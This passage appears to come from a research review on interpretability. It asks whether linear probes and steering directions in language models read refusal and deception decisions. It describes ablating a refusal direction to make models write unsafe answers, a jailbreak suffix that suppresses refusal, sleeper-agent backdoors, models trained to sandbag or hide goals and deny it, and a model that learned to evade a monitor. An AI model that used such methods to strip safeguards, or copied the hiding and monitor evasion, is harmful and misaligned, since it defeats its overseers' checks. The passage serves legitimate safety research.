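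Misrepresentation matters because representations should help explain a model's failures. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher thinks it has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can shift the activation towards "noun" and see whether BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical. Similarly, if a model refuses to help the novelist with a burglary scene and the probe wrongly reads "harmful", shifting the activation towards "harmless" should make the model help.

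This criterion suits recognition better than decision. A state that registers harm can be false because it describes the request, whereas a decision to refuse doesn't describe the request, so it can be bad but not false. The nearest equivalent to a false decision is a state that normally leads to refusal but on some occasion does not. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the criterion out because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. It also objects to making representation relative to a task, though it accepts that this may suit Harding's practical purpose.

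In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out four criteria for a state that works like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They treat all four as matters of degree. They write about belief rather than decision, and the criteria change somewhat when applied to refusal.

A belief probe is accurate if its readings are mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. A refusal probe would be accurate if its readings agreed with what the model goes on to do. Herrmann and Levinstein show why accuracy isn't enough. In earlier work, they re-examined probes that classified simple statements of fact as true or false with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes were detecting something that correlated with truth in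 plain statements but not in negated ones. A refusal probe tested only on blunt criminal requests and household chores could have the same weakness.

Coherence requires the reading to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. The second requirement does not apply to decisions, because a model may refuse one wording of a request and answer another. A correct refusal reading must then differ between the two wordings.

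Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects, so a single refusal probe should work for requests about burglary, malware and medical advice. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model could track truth in different ways for different subjects and still have beliefs in some sense, though it would have no single representation of them. The same could be true of refusal, and some studies report several refusal directions.

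Use is the hardest of the four criteria to test for a belief. An honest speaker and a liar both do better with true beliefs but act on them in opposite ways, so a researcher who changes a model's belief must know the model's aims to predict what it will do. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest simple cases, such as pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and seeing whether the model stops recommending an umbrella for the rain. Use is much easier to test for refusal, because refusal has a characteristic output. Someone who claims to have found a refusal decision therefore has less excuse for not testing whether the model acts on it.

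### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, carried out the best-known test of this kind, on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction from the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then tested the effects of removing and adding it. If the model relies on this direction to refuse, removing it should stop refusals of harmful requests, and adding it should cause refusals of harmless ones. Testing both matters because general damage to a model might stop it refusing, but would be unlikely to make it refuse a harmless request, such as one to discuss yoga.

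Both predictions held. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and answered most of 100 harmless ones. Removing the direction lowered refusal rates and led the models to write unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse even harmless requests. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, removal raised the share of harmful answers in three Qwen models from under 10% to about 80%. The effect was far smaller in three Llama-2 models with their default instructions, where the share rose from almost nothing to between 4% and 23%. Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, which seems too strong for the Llama-2 models under those instructions.

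They also checked whether removing the direction harmed the models' other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge with the direction removed and 79.9% with it intact. In all but two models, scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within the margin of error. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell consistently, perhaps because its questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which a model with the direction intact might decline to discuss. These checks serve the same purpose as Harding's demand that everything else stay unchanged, although a benchmark score is a much coarser measure than a set of probes.

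It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their contrast between harmful and harmless instructions cannot separate the two, since the models refuse nearly everything harmful. With the direction added, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction may represent danger and so have led the model to refuse, or the model may have begun to refuse and then cited danger because that is the usual reason for refusing.

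A further experiment used a string of text that makes the smallest Qwen model answer harmful requests. The reading was how strongly the activations pointed along the refusal direction. Adding the string to harmful requests lowered it to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The requests were as harmful as before, so the reading followed what the model did. However, the attention heads that contribute most to the direction had shifted from the request to the added string, so the model may not have detected the harm in the first place. The experiment covers only one model and one string.

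Arditi and colleagues showed that a direction controlling refusal exists, but an accurate refusal probe may read something else. They had many candidate directions for each model and picked the one that most effectively changed refusal without disturbing other behaviour, not the one that best predicted refusal. To claim that a particular probe reads the decision, a researcher would have to run the two-sided test on that probe's own direction. Even then, a positive result can mislead, as it did in the toy model.

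### Matching the evidence to the claim

A use requirement this strict would rule out much of what researchers publish about models, including work that makes no claim about mechanisms. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by letting the claim determine the evidence. They distinguish claims about what a model does, about what effects its behaviour has, and about why the behaviour occurs. Applied to refusal, their scheme looks like this:

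| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model refuses 95% of burglary requests | Counts of outputs, under a stated definition and test | Monitoring, follow-up research, disclosure |
| Functional impact | Its refusals leave people with medical questions worse informed | A consistent effect across prompts and users, usually checked with people | Limits on deployment, regulation |
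| Causal-mechanistic | It refuses because of a particular internal state | Interventions, and tests of other explanations | Safety arguments that must hold in new conditions |

These need not be established in order, so a study can establish a mechanism without first showing that the behaviour harms anyone. Gupta and colleagues cite the refusal-direction experiment as a precedent for causal evidence because it combined a targeted intervention, a prediction that could have failed, and a check on the model's general ability.

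Probe accuracy does not fit clearly into the scheme, because it shows that the activations contain some information, which is more than a fact about outputs but less than a mechanism. Gupta and colleagues treat it as correlational evidence that cannot support a causal claim, and they ask researchers to weaken any wording that goes beyond their evidence. A researcher could report that a probe at layer 20 predicts refusal with an AUROC of 0.98. To report that the model has decided to refuse by layer 20, the researcher would need to run interventions and rule out that the probe reads the topic of the request.

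One objection is that demands for better evidence can delay action, as they did with tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify precautions, but they don't think this justifies describing the evidence as strong.

### Why an alarm can do without use

People who use probes as detectors can agree that a reading shows a decision only if the model acts on what the probe reads, because they don't need the reading to show a decision. Barez and colleagues give the example of a 2024 probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", which are models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt, such as a mention of the year 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues derived the probe from a few pairs of prompts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?" The pairs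 had nothing to do with the trigger or the misbehaviour, but the probe picked out triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99.

MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to how differently the models processed triggered and untriggered prompts. The two groups of activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The probe's success is therefore almost no evidence of which direction, if any, the models acted on. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the trigger is present.

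The reply holds as long as the user wants only a warning and the new cases resemble those on which the probe was tested. It fails for anyone who wants to change the behaviour or explain it. An engineer trying to stop a model from refusing harmless questions gains nothing by altering a feature the model does not use, however well that feature predicts refusals. Similarly, if a hospital asks why its model refused a nurse's question about a drug dose, a feature that merely accompanies refusals does not explain the refusal.

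Detector users also have their own reason to care whether the model uses the feature a probe reads when conditions change. A feature that only accompanies a decision is a reliable sign of it only while the two occur together, and nothing in the model has to keep them together, as the novelist's request showed in the toy model.

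## The view that there may be no single decision to read

Any test of a deception probe compares its scores with labels, so someone must first decide which replies were deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers cannot yet do this with confidence for the cases that matter most. These are cases of strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Whether a reply fits that definition depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, and it may be impossible to determine either from a transcript.

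Even when everyone agrees on what a model did, its choice may not correspond to any single variable inside the model that a probe could read. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies of refusal, where it is usually clear whether the model refused.

### Reflexes and strategies

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. Passive deception doesn't depend on the situation. A stick insect looks like a twig whether or not a bird is nearby. Conditioned deception is a response to a cue. It may be inborn, as when an opossum plays dead, or learned, as when a dog whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. In tactical deception, the deceiver acts to influence what someone else believes. A poker player bluffs hoping an opponent will fold, and would play the hand differently against someone who never folds.

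A single episode often fits both a reflex and a strategy. A dog's whining can mislead its owner whether it is a habit or a trick, and the two explanations predict different behavior only when the owner plainly doesn't believe the dog. If the dog keeps whining anyway, it is probably following a habit. Similarly, suppose researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice. To find out whether it is trying to mislead her, they could tell it that she already has the answer key. A model trying to mislead her would then have no reason to give wrong answers, but a trained response to her name would persist. A probe reading from the original conversation cannot replace this comparison unless researchers have already used such comparisons to establish what the reading means.

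Real cases can be harder to classify. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the final decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, because the training was so narrow, but say that further investigation is needed to tell.

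A habit and a plan may have little in common inside the model. If a test set gives both the same label, a probe that detected every plan but missed every habit would look mediocre.

### Playing a liar, or believing the lie

Many deception tests put the model in an invented situation. In one from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but it also wrote stage directions such as "I snap to attention". It may not have been trying to deceive anyone, just as a novelist whose character lies is not trying to deceive the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often named AI researchers, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications. The same doubt applies to the insider-trading scenario on which the Apollo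 probes did so well, because the model there plays a trading bot called Alpha.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that even good causal evidence about the mechanism behind a false statement may leave open whose objective the mechanism serves. If the prompt, the training or the software around the model already supplies a reason to deceive, the behaviour is not evidence that the model has a further aim of its own.

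It is also unclear how far the contrast between playing a liar and being one applies to a language model. An actor has their own personality to return to when the stakes rise, but the helpful assistant that a chat model presents is itself a character that training has made likely, and there may be no actor behind it.

In their most instructive example, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They did this in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. If a user then asks Gemini what it is and it answers "Qwen", this looks like an ideal lie to study, because the researchers know the truth, the model can answer without written reasoning, and a monitor that reads only the text has no obvious clue that anything is wrong.

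Smith and colleagues tested whether Gemini was pretending by following up with "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" After the MASK scenarios, Gemini almost always went back to identifying itself as Gemini. After the Qwen prompt it normally did not, and it gave up the claim only after long interrogation with convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts resembling jailbreaks. If the system prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, the follow-up did restore the Gemini identity. Gemini also gave up the identities of obviously fictional characters and political figures more readily than that of Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" a sincere mistake.

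Smith and colleagues considered whether Gemini was merely obeying its system prompt, and rejected this because the "pretend" version had a different effect. That comparison doesn't quite rule it out, because a model told that it is Qwen would contradict its instructions by dropping the identity, while a model told to pretend would not. The fact that implausible identities didn't stick is better evidence of a change in belief, though Smith and colleagues describe it as anecdotal.

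Suppose that a probe separates the "I am Qwen" replies from ordinary "I am Gemini" replies with an AUROC of 0.99. The probe may have read a decision to lie if Gemini was lying, the acting if it was acting, or the new belief if it had changed its mind. The AUROC would be the same in all three cases because the replies and their labels would be the same. High accuracy against the label "decided to deceive" therefore cannot show that the probe read such a decision unless there are independent grounds for the label. Steering wouldn't help much either. If removing the probe's direction made Gemini give its real name, this would show that the direction affects which name it gives, which is consistent with all three explanations.

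Smith and colleagues trace the difficulty to how people attribute beliefs. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so someone who knows two of the three can often work out the other. We can reasonably guess that an animal wants food and safety, so we can infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's desires are uncertain, its beliefs shift with the prompt, and its only actions in a chat are to produce more words. Several combinations of beliefs and desires may fit the same transcript equally well, and in some cases there may be no fact about which is correct.

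### Five ways around the label problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They think all of them are valuable but that none is enough alone.

One approach is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of its intentions. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but detecting them still requires knowing what the model believes, so reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs remain problems. This approach would also miss a good deal because, as researchers writing for Anthropic note, a model can conceal much without asserting anything false.

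Hollinsworth and colleagues took this approach, which they say avoids "many, but not all" of the problems. They count a model as believing a statement if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once any pressure to say otherwise is gone, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. They rely mainly on the first test, the least disputable of the three, for their training data.

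Beliefs that come from training are harder cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. Their probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of the denials to free users. They suggest that the persona free users meet may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. They also tested a model from Cooney and colleagues that underperforms at maths and denies it. The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on this model, but it rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. They argue, partly from a separate method of reading activations, that this model too may not have believed it had the goal. They may well be right, but if researchers revise a label because it conflicts with the probe's output, the label is no longer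 an independent test of the probe.

Written reasoning offers a clearer label, because there is little to dispute when a model writes that it intends to mislead the user. But any deception the model doesn't write about is labelled as honesty. A probe could then score perfectly by detecting written plans, and the score wouldn't show whether it also detects silent deception. Smith and colleagues expected silent deception to become more feasible as models improved, and Hollinsworth and colleagues cite 2026 research showing that models can do more without written reasoning.

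Researchers can also train a belief into a model and teach the model to deny it. They must check that the model acquired the belief and not just the habit of denying it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They found stronger evidence in their own models. One, trained to believe that its user is female, used feminine word forms when it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, yet denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Cooney and colleagues point out that the approach is still circular, because showing that a model holds a belief it denies already means detecting a lie. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method can catch.

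A fourth option is to study agents, whose actions can contradict their words. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this approach, but apparent deception has more possible explanations in realistic settings, and much of it may be reflex.

Finally, detectors that work on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic deception to test on. The research group EleutherAI noted a similar gap in its retrospective on a lie-detection contest, where a judge could often check the lies against facts without understanding any goal or intent.

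### Many directions for one behaviour

A clear label may not correspond to a single variable inside the model. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may contain nothing that represents them, because each one results from a separate search through possible moves. Smith and colleagues offer the example as proof that regular behaviour need not have a common internal cause, though they doubt that language models work in quite this way.

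Refusal is a good place to look for such a cause because Arditi and colleagues seemed to have found one, a single refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate mean-difference direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime, and others concerned requests that were incomplete, that the model lacked the means to fulfill, or that treated it as human. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values in Gemma were between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were close to 0. Some of this variation may come from the subject matter of the prompts.

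They then steered each model along each direction on 200 prompts, half of which it normally refused. In Gemma, all 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92%, both for requests it should refuse and for those it should answer. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. The direction from requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is not human, and the one from incomplete requests produced terse expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one control knob. But the similar refusal rates are partly a ceiling effect, since rates can hardly differ once a model refuses nearly everything, and in Qwen the direction from incomplete requests had almost no effect.

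Ablation showed more of a difference. Removing any one category's direction stopped at most 14% of refusals in Gemma and 39% in Llama, though a few single directions did better in Qwen. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. (The paper also reports that removing the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% to 14% of refusals that it stopped in this test.)

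A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that each category's direction is c + sᵢ, where c is common to all 11 and sᵢ belongs to category i alone, and that all these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Any two category directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If c controls refusal, steering along any of them causes refusal, because each contains some c. Now take a refused request from category j, with activation c + sⱼ. Ablating the direction of another category i leaves

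½c + sⱼ − ½sᵢ

so half of c survives, which may be enough for the model to refuse. Ablating the average of all 11 directions leaves

sⱼ − s̄

where s̄ is the average of the separate parts, and c is gone. On this account none of the 11 directions is the decision, because each mixes the part that controls refusal with something about the type of request. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they broke activations down with sparse autoencoders: a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal, and a long tail of features specific to one or a few.

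Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions more directly. They didn't average activations. They used gradient descent to find directions that pass Arditi and colleagues' two-sided test while changing the model's other answers as little as possible. In every model they tested, they found whole cones of such directions. A cone consists of all the mixtures

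λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which the b's are at right angles and no λ is negative. The cones had up to five dimensions, although the directions became less reliable as the dimension grew, especially in small models.

Two coordinates are enough to reproduce a cone. Suppose a harmful request gives the activations (x, y) = (1, 1), a harmless one gives (0, 0), and the model refuses whenever x + y exceeds 1.5. Ablating the x direction on the harmful request leaves (0, 1), whose sum is 1, so the model answers. Ablating the y direction has the same effect. Adding 2 to either coordinate of the harmless request makes the model refuse, so both directions pass the two-sided test. Every direction between them also passes, since ablating the one at angle θ from the x axis leaves a sum of 1 − sin 2θ, which is at most 1.

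The sum x + y determines what the model does, and of all the directions in the cone, only the diagonal gives a reading proportional to that sum. A researcher who had found only the x direction might mistake it for the decision. But the model would answer a request with activations (1, 0), even though that request would get the highest reading on the x probe.

Wollschläger and colleagues also asked whether refusal has separate mechanisms. They first found that ablating one direction could weaken another in later layers, even when the two were at right angles. They then searched for directions that leave each other unchanged at every layer, and found several that still controlled refusal, each less effective than the last. In one small Gemma model, ablating several together worked better than ablating one. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one contributor, but independent contributions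 could still be added into a single result, as x and y are.

More recent work suggests that the word "refusal" may cover different mechanisms. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals that a model makes only because its instructions are to refuse everything. In two small models, one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and different methods of finding it worked about equally well. Even five directions together failed to control the instructed refusals, since ablating them barely affected refusal in Llama and made Qwen incoherent. However, the comparison is uneven because the directions for harmful requests came from activations at the end of the prompt, while those for instructed refusals came from the end of a finished reply, where the text already contains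 the refusal. The second set may have captured what a refusal looks like once written instead of what leads to one.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly found that activations vary along more dimensions when a model wrongly refuses harmless requests than when it refuses harmful ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that more mechanisms are involved, since the harmless requests may have been more varied.

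### Replies to the doubters

Many choices have labels that don't depend on what the model believes, such as whether an agent called a tool or whether a model answered yes or no. Some research on deception can use such labels too. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes five situations, including a bluffing game and a negotiation, in which deceiving is useful but nobody prompts the model to do it. The labels record whether the model's action was deceptive. The researchers also measured how often the model would go on to deceive from different points in its reasoning. The rate often held steady for long stretches and then changed abruptly at a particular sentence. That looks more like a decision than a gradual drift, although a model playing a car seller may still be acting a part.

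Labels like these don't show why the model acted as it did, but a claim about what it decided may not need that.

Finding many directions also does not rule out a single decision to read. A choice that the model spreads over many components can still have a single summary, provided that the summary predicts the action and that changing it changes the action. The margin in an election is a similar summary, since it settles the result even when no single voter does. In the two-coordinate example, the summary is x + y. When a model must answer "Yes" or "No" in one token, the difference between the two words' final scores is always such a summary, and at temperature zero its sign determines which word the model writes. But a reading that late reveals little more than the answer itself, so the interesting question is whether an equally good summary exists earlier in the computation.

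For refusal, Joad and colleagues' mixed direction comes fairly close to a single summary, although between 13% and 30% of refusals remained after it was removed. Any such summary is also limited in scope. Wang and colleagues found that the direction controlling refusals of harmful requests had little effect on instructed refusals, so a number based on it would describe only one kind of refusal. The reply is harder to use for deception, because checking that a number predicts deception requires the labels that are in dispute.

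## Whether the direction that predicts best is the one that drives behaviour

The direction that best predicts a model's choice may not be the best one for changing it, though researchers often expect one direction to do both. They train a probe, find that it predicts refusals, and then steer with the probe's weights. In the toy model of the burglary requests, the probe's direction was a poor guide to what drove refusal because the probe had picked up a cue that accompanied refusal in the training data. The best directions for prediction and steering can differ even without such a cue, because a good probe also has to cancel noise.

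### How cancelling noise tilts a probe

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain recording. One sensor picks up a brain signal s plus the heartbeat d, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, since (s + d) − d = s. The best classifier therefore gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1, which are equally strong even though the second sensor contains none of the signal.

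Whether this matters depends on what the weights are for. Someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs an accurate readout and can use the weights as they are. A surgeon who assumed that large weights show where a brain function is located might cut the wrong tissue.

The same thing happens with activations. Let Δμ be the mean difference between the two classes, and let Σ be the covariance matrix within each class, which records how much each coordinate varies and how far the coordinates vary together. A probe with weights w separates the class averages by w·Δμ, while its scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. The best separator makes the gap large compared with the spread, so it maximises

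(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that Σw must be proportional to Δμ, and therefore

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

If both classes have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC, and as the amount of training data grows, logistic regression approaches the same direction.

Suppose that Δμ = (2, 0), so refused and answered requests differ only in the first coordinate. Suppose also that each coordinate has variance 1 within each class and that the two have a correlation of 0.9, so that Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. Then

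Σ⁻¹Δμ = (2/0.19) × (1, −0.9)

The probe gives the second coordinate nearly as much weight as the first, although the classes do not differ there, because subtracting it removes most of the noise in the first. A probe along Δμ has class averages 2 apart and a standard deviation of 1, for an AUROC of 0.92. With weights (1, −0.9), the averages are still 2 apart, but the standard deviation falls to 0.44 and the AUROC rises to 0.999.

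Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the direction in which the signal appears in the data an activation pattern. Multiplying the filter by the covariance of the data gives the pattern. Here Σ × (1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0), which points along the first coordinate, as it should.

In real language models, a probe's weights point well away from its pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the weights, the pattern and the difference of means for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The pattern and the difference of means were almost identical, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in the Llama model and 0.23 in the Qwen model. The weights also depended more than the difference of means on which questions were in the training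 set. Among five versions of each probe, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means.

The tilt also affects ablation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that removing one direction erases all linearly readable information about a concept only if that direction is the pattern. In the example, removing (1, −0.9) leaves the class averages about (0.9, 1.0) apart, and a new probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.75. Removing (1, 0) instead leaves no difference between the averages. So if ablating a probe's own direction doesn't change behaviour, a researcher can't conclude that the model ignores the concept, because later layers may still be able to read it.

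### A geometry in which the two directions match

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch tried to reconcile the two roles in a 2024 paper. A steering direction and a probe are different kinds of object, since the first moves the model from one activation to another and the second turns an activation into a number. It's easy to use one in place of the other because both are lists of numbers of the same length.

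Park and colleagues proposed measuring lengths and angles with what they called the causal inner product. They chose it so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are at right angles, and they estimated it from the covariance of the vectors that the model uses to score each word in its vocabulary. In this geometry, a matrix converts each measurement into a matching displacement. The same is true of the two-coordinate example if its own covariance is used to define the geometry, because multiplying the probe (1, −0.9) by Σ gives a displacement along (1, 0).

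This gives a rule for converting a probe's weights before adding them to the activations. It does not justify steering with the raw weights, as researchers do when they skip the conversion.

The algebra also doesn't show which direction drives behaviour, because it describes how activations vary between requests, not what later layers do with them. If later layers use only the first coordinate, a push of length 1 along the mean difference moves that coordinate by 1, while the same push along the probe moves it by 0.74. If they instead cancel the noise as the probe does, by responding to the first coordinate minus 0.9 times the second, a push of length 1 along the probe changes that quantity by 1.35, while the same push along the mean difference changes it by 1. Finding out which case is closer to the truth takes an experiment.

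### Testing the directions in between

Sadeghi and Becker ran such an experiment in November 2026 on three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Most earlier comparisons had set one trained probe against the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a whole series of directions between the two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how far the direction ignores the covariance. When λ is small, the direction cancels as much noise as it can. As λ grows, it turns towards Δμ. For the two-coordinate example, with a model that uses only the first coordinate, the series looks like this:

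| λ | Direction | AUROC as a probe | Movement of the first coordinate per unit of push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.988 | 0.91 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 0.936 | 0.997 |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0.921 | 1 |

A steering direction can seem more effective than another just because it disturbs the model more. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker measured how much steering along each one changed the model's next-word probabilities on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, then compared the directions at the strengths that produced the same small change.

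They studied truthfulness, using true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and sentiment, using positive and negative reviews. The best probes used λ between about one and three times the average variance of a coordinate, and had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98. The mean difference was a worse probe, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best with directions much nearer to the mean difference, at λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance. For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

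Geometry explains much of this. The directions near the best probe had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, Δμ, so most of each push was at right angles to Δμ. Within the budget, the researchers could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along these directions, which was not enough to compensate. A prediction based only on these two facts, assuming that only movement along Δμ affects behaviour, closely matched the shape of the steering curves, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. It underestimated the effect of some intermediate directions on sentiment, so movement at right angles to Δμ must sometimes steer too.

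Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions were, although the two ranges overlapped slightly in four. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of the Llama model, where steering along the mean difference had almost no effect. The 60 results are far from independent, since they come from three models and two datasets. The pattern also held when the probe and the steering used the same texts.

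The best steering direction was less consistent. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%. When the probe read the same text that the researchers steered, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, whether an intermediate direction worked best depended on the layer and on whether the researchers added the direction or rotated the activation towards it. The results are therefore better evidence against steering with an untested probe direction than for any particular replacement.

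Truthfulness and sentiment are properties of text, so the finding need not carry over to a model's choices. Sadeghi and Becker's third concept is closer to a choice. They let the models answer "I don't know" to factual questions, and trained a probe to distinguish questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts from those it answered correctly at least once. The model had declined to answer most of the first group, so the direction largely separated abstaining from answering. On questions the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering along the mean difference increased abstentions by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering along the probe's direction increased them by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it worked almost as well in two of the three models. This is only one concept at one layer per model, but it suggests that the gap may be smaller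 for choices than for properties of text.

### Choosing between two instructions

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found a wide gap between predicting behaviour and driving it, in a case where the model is clearly making a choice. They gave models a system prompt and a user message that made opposite demands. For example, one asked for an answer in JSON, a data format, and the other for plain prose. A program could check which instruction the model had followed. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts.

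They trained three linear probes on that model's activations at the last prompt token to predict which instruction would win. The covariance-adjusted direction Σ⁻¹Δμ had the highest balanced accuracy, at 0.97, followed by logistic regression at 0.92 and the mean difference at 0.81. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the prompts and the order of the instructions reached 0.80, so the mean difference captured hardly any information beyond those three features. The three directions had little in common. The average cosine between the mean difference and the covariance-adjusted direction was 0.02, about the same as for two random directions.

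The researchers then tried to make the model obey the system prompt in four of the conflicts. Without steering, it did so in 13.2% of its coherent replies. Steering along Σ⁻¹Δμ, the best separator, raised this to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. The most effective direction, the average of four logistic probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%. Counting only coherent replies mattered because another setting appeared to double compliance to 27.6%, but 98.3% of the replies it produced were repetition loops.

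This experiment shows that the most accurate separator can steer badly while directions made from less accurate probes steer well. It doesn't show that the mean difference steers better, because the direction that steered best was itself made from probes and the steering results don't include the mean difference. Alone, the four logistic probes produced between 11% and 26% compliance at a strength where their average produced 39.5%. Averaging probably helps because it keeps what the four probes share, as it seems to do for directions computed from different kinds of refusal.

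The researchers also used almost no regularisation (which λ controls in Sadeghi and Becker's series) when computing the covariance-adjusted direction, so it cancelled noise as much as the data allowed. A better-regularised version might have steered more effectively. The steering results also come from one model and four conflicts about format and style.

### Which parts of a probe the model uses

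The truth probe in *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026) mixed features that Gemma-2-9B used with features that only helped the probe. The study measured how much each kind mattered.

The researchers told the model to answer incorrectly when it judged factual statements to be true or false. They took a direction that earlier researchers had developed for reading truth, and at layer 20 it separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Then they broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum

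h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_k d_k

Each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps most of the f's at zero, in the hope that each feature will stand for something recognisable. This autoencoder had 16,384 features.

They ranked the features by importance to the probe using the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe's weights. They then ranked them by importance to the model using the gradient of its output, which measures how much a tiny change in a feature would shift that output towards "True" or "False". Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings, and 22 of the top 200. This overlap is still far larger than chance, which would give averages of 0.02 and 2.4.

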